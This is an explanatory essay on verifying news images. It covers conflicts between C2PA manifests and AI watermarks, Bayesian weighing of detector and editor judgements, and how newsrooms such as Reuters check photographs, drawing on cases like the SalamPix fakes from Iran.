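An image's manifest and watermark can each pass verification and still contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines images whose valid manifest records only ordinary editing but whose watermark identifies them as AI-generated. Nobody had to break any cryptography to make them, because the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to declare that an image came from AI.

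The team sorted images into four states, one of which has two forms.

| State | Valid manifest | AI watermark | What a checker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent zone | No | No | Nothing from either source |
| Fragile provenance | No | Yes | AI was involved, but no record confirms or contradicts it |
| Authenticated content | Yes | No | Only what the signer declared |
| Verified synthetic | Yes, and it declares AI | Yes | Both sources agree |
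| Authenticated fake | Yes, but it doesn't declare AI | Yes | The two sources conflict |

The researchers put one image into Content Credentials Verify, a public tool that reads manifests. The tool described the image as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending on which manifest they had attached. It also warned that the certificate's issuer was not recognised, because the researchers had signed the manifests with their own certificate. A certificate from a recognised issuer would have removed the warning.

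They propose a joint check that tests whether the manifest is valid, whether it declares the use of AI, and whether the image contains a watermark, then looks up the combination in the table. The team tested it on 3,500 files, consisting of seven versions each of 500 synthetic images. Of these files, 2,000 contained the contradiction, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified every file correctly.

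This perfect score depended heavily on the watermark. The decoder counted the watermark as present if more than 75% of its 256 ones and zeros matched. Unmarked images matched about 50% on average, while even the most damaged marked image matched 90%, so no file came close to the threshold. A weaker watermark might not have survived, which would have left the manifest as the only evidence, and the image would have counted as authenticated content. Nemecek and colleagues consider that outcome more dangerous than the contradiction, because the joint check can't detect it.

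The tests also included no genuine photographs, so the results don't show how the check would treat honest photographers. It could easily be unfair to them. Suppose a photographer removes a speck with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then saves the picture in a program whose manifest records editing but not AI. The joint check would label the picture an "authenticated fake", although the scene is real. The contradiction is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which record is misleading, or whether either is. A person would have to find out what the AI changed.

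Microsoft's sequence would miss the contradiction, because it stops as soon as it finds a manifest that matches the image. Microsoft's list of 60 combinations doesn't include a matching manifest with a watermark that leads to a different record. Young and colleagues are consistent, since they never treat a valid manifest as proof that its statements are true. Still, it would be safer to read the watermark every time, because the extra check takes little effort and can reveal a problem that isn't visible from the manifest alone.

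When Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no working system that compared manifests with watermarks. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a public tool that reads both manifests and SynthID watermarks, and in July it let developers build the same check into their own software. This partly fills the gap, but the check covers only OpenAI's own content, according to the company's developer guide, *Content provenance*.

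### Multiplying the evidence

For most pictures there is no manifest or watermark to read, so people have to combine weaker evidence, such as a detector's flag and their own impression. Bayes' rule allows them to do this by multiplication. They start with the odds that the image is synthetic and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2

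Suppose 10% of the images a newsroom receives are synthetic, so the odds that a given image is synthetic are 1 to 9. An editor, like the judge in the earlier example, catches 53% of synthetic images and wrongly rejects 32% of real ones. She is therefore about 1.66 times as likely to label an image "synthetic" if it is synthetic than if it is real (0.53 / 0.32). A detector that catches 80% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones has a ratio of 16.

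| Evidence | Combined ratio | Odds that the image is synthetic | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Editor says "synthetic" | 1.66 | 0.18 | 16% |
| Detector flags it | 16 | 1.78 | 64% |
| Detector flags it, editor says "real" | 11.1 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Detector flags it, editor says "synthetic" | 26.5 | 2.94 | 75% |

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 images, 100 are synthetic and 900 are real. The detector flags 80 of the synthetic images and 45 of the real ones, so 64% of its flags are right. The editor then reviews those 125 images and rejects 53% of the synthetic ones (about 42) and 32% of the real ones (about 14). About 75% of the images that the detector flags and the editor rejects are synthetic.

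The editor's opinion provides some evidence, but most of it comes from the detector. Even when both judge a picture to be fake, one in four of those pictures is real. That error rate is far too high for a newspaper to accuse someone of faking a photograph.

#### When two checks notice the same flaw

The multiplication assumes that the editor is equally likely to reject a real photograph whether or not the detector has flagged it. This will often be false. If both take smooth skin as a sign of a fake, for example, both will tend to mistake a heavily retouched portrait of a real person for one.

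Suppose that among the images the detector has flagged, the editor rejects 60% of the synthetic ones and 50% of the real ones. Her verdict then has a ratio of only 1.2, and the chance that an image is synthetic rises from 64% to 68%. Multiplying by 1.66 would give 75%, but it would count the same evidence, the smooth skin, twice. If she rejected every image the detector flagged, her ratio would be 1 and her agreement would add no information.

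Automation bias has the same effect if the editor sees the detector's score before making up her mind. Similar tools can also make the same mistakes, as the chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested often did. Checking a chatbot's answer with a person is therefore probably more useful than checking it with another chatbot.

Evidence from outside the image can outweigh both the editor's judgement and the detector's result. In an invented example, journalists can find a second, independent photograph of the same scene for 60% of the real news pictures they check, but for only 2% of the fakes. Finding such a photograph would multiply the odds that the picture is synthetic by 0.02 / 0.60, or one thirtieth, reducing the chance from 75% to about 9%.

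The calculation is reliable only if the rates used in it are accurate. A detector's hit rate can fall sharply when fakes come from a new generator, and nobody has measured how often interviewing a photographer exposes a lie, so few newsrooms could calculate a reliable percentage for a breaking story. Multiplying the rates is still useful for deciding what to do next, because it shows that a different kind of evidence is usually worth more than another opinion about the same pixels.

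### An unsigned photograph in a newsroom

News agencies largely work this way. Reuters (2026) describes how its journalists verify pictures from the public. They sort through hundreds of photographs and videos a day and may publish a dozen. One of the hundreds might be an unsigned photograph of a railway bridge damaged by an earthquake, like the picture of Carlisle Bridge.

Journalists try to find the person who took a photo or video, confirm their identity and, if possible, interview them. Software can help to trace the account, but a journalist has to judge whether the story makes sense. Someone who was there should be able to say where they stood and what happened next. In a guide that predates today's image generators, First Draft (2017) suggested running a reverse image search on the uploader's profile photograph and checking their earlier posts for a reason to have been at the scene,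 such as a holiday or a job nearby.

Next, someone searches for earlier copies of the picture. If it appeared online a year ago, it can't show last night's earthquake, whether or not AI made it. Software finds possible matches, but a person should confirm that they show the same scene. Without that check, a new photograph can be mistaken for an old one, as Grok's false claim about the photograph of the bombed school in Minab shows. Failing to find an earlier copy proves little, and First Draft still wanted confirmation from the uploader when a picture seemed to be the first version online.

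Journalists check the location by comparing the picture with maps, satellite images and street views. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* identified the cemetery at Minab this way. The same comparison would show whether the bridge's arches, the river bank and the fence were in the right places.

A match between a picture and a real place is good evidence against a false caption, but weaker evidence that the picture wasn't made with AI. Reuters warns that people can give a generator photographs of real places and have it alter them. A synthetic picture based on a genuine photograph of Carlisle Bridge could have every arch in the right place.

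The journalists then check the time. Shadows can show roughly when someone took a photograph, and weather reports show whether it was raining then. If the earthquake struck at night and a daylight picture was online before dawn, the picture can't show the earthquake's damage. Metadata may give a time and the type of device, though a forger can change unsigned entries.

Pictures from other witnesses may be the most useful evidence. After an immigration officer killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, an image circulated that supposedly showed her moments before her death. According to Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet*, Reuters compared it with verified photographs from the scene and found that her position in the car, her expression and the background didn't match. Reuters also noticed inconsistent lighting and consulted outside experts, but the mismatches would have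 been evidence against the image even if the lighting had been consistent.

Reuters also runs every photograph and video through several AI detectors. It describes them as "not foolproof", and its journalists sometimes can't draw a firm conclusion from the results. People in the newsroom make the final judgement.

#### Why these judgements survive better generators

Many of these steps involve looking at the picture, but the important ones don't depend on whether it looks real. Journalists compare it with evidence its maker didn't control, such as a weather record or a stranger's photograph. A better generator can make broken stone more convincing, but it can't give the uploader ten years of posts about living in Lancaster or change what the railway's engineers find when they inspect the bridge.

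A determined deceiver can fake some of this too, by setting up several accounts and generating the same collapse from different angles. Journalists therefore have to judge whether the witnesses are independent. Ten accounts that appeared on the same day and never posted about anything else are more like one witness than ten.

People also have to decide what to do when the checks don't settle the matter. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump posted a photograph that he said showed Maduro in handcuffs aboard an American warship. *The New York Times* rejected other supposed pictures of Maduro, partly because a detector flagged problems and partly because his clothes and an aircraft window looked inconsistent. It couldn't fully verify Trump's photograph but published it anyway, with an explanation. According to Trusting News, the paper's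 director of photography, Meaghan Looram, wrote that "there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images".

The decision was defensible because the president's choice to post the picture was news in itself. A more accurate detector would have helped editors judge whether the picture was authentic, but they would still have had to decide whether readers needed to see it and what to tell them about it.

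### Whether more layers are worth having

More checks cost more, and they can make people careless. In March 2026 several news organisations discovered that they had published fake pictures from Iran supplied by reputable agencies. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, trace the pictures to an Iranian agency called SalamPix, which supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which in turn passed them on to other agencies. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* got a manipulated image through three of those agencies, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL used three AI-generated ones. The Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database. Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster that published the account, had also used SalamPix images.

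Several professional organisations had handled the pictures, but this does not work as a layered strategy if each agency assumes that the one before it has checked them. Four agencies then provide no more evidence than one. German law encourages this assumption through an "agency privilege", which generally lets media rely on material from established agencies. Once somebody raised the alarm, DW's fact-checkers found garbled writing, bulging walls and a gunman with mismatched shoes. These flaws were in plain view, and training courses teach people to notice them, but newsrooms had reason to trust the pictures.

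The workload objection is just as serious. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day in 2026. The intelligence analysts took 27 seconds per picture, and at that rate, looking at each image once would occupy about 130 people full-time. A detector could do it faster, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag about 1,400 genuine photographs every day.

Newsrooms need to check only the images they intend to publish, and to be most careful where a mistake would do the most harm. Software can read manifests and watermarks on every image received, because that is quick and produces few false alarms. People can then spend their time on pictures that are about to be used as evidence of something important. Newsrooms should fully check several pictures from a new supplier before trusting the rest, and an alarm about one picture should prompt a review of everything from the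 same source, as it did with SalamPix.

A single picture might have a valid manifest, an AI watermark and a detector score of 40%, and few viewers would know how to interpret them together. Showing viewers all three results would probably be worse than showing none. A short explanation of what somebody checked, and how, would be more useful. Trusting News recommends that journalists provide one because anyone can write "verified" next to a picture.

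Extra layers also take time, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie can work even if verification later exposes it, as long as it first creates "an interval of doubt". They would put more effort into protecting evidence from the moment someone records it. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses encrypt their pictures and control the identifying data attached to them. Platforms would then have to preserve records of origin instead of removing them on upload, and avoid overstating what detection can do.

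The newsroom's procedure works least well for witnesses in danger. During the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, people in Shiraz photographed blood on a pavement. The pictures showed only the ground, with no landmarks to compare with a map, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. Interviewing the photographers could have exposed them, and guards at checkpoints were searching phones and detaining people who had footage of the protests. A cautious editor might leave such pictures out, even though the danger that makes them hard to verify also makes them rare and valuable.

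Fakes on the same subject make the editor's position worse. In April the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran on the social network X and presented it as a picture of the January killings. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh and Full Fact both exposed it as a fake. According to Alimardani and Rigot, the exposed fake then helped the Iranian government argue that all evidence of the killings was suspect. The fact-checkers were right, but their verdict applied only to that image. None of the evidence in the Human Rights Activists News Agency's 1,350-page record of the crackdown depends on it. Fact-checkers who expose a fake of a real event should say in the same post that the event was real, because many readers will see nothing else about it.
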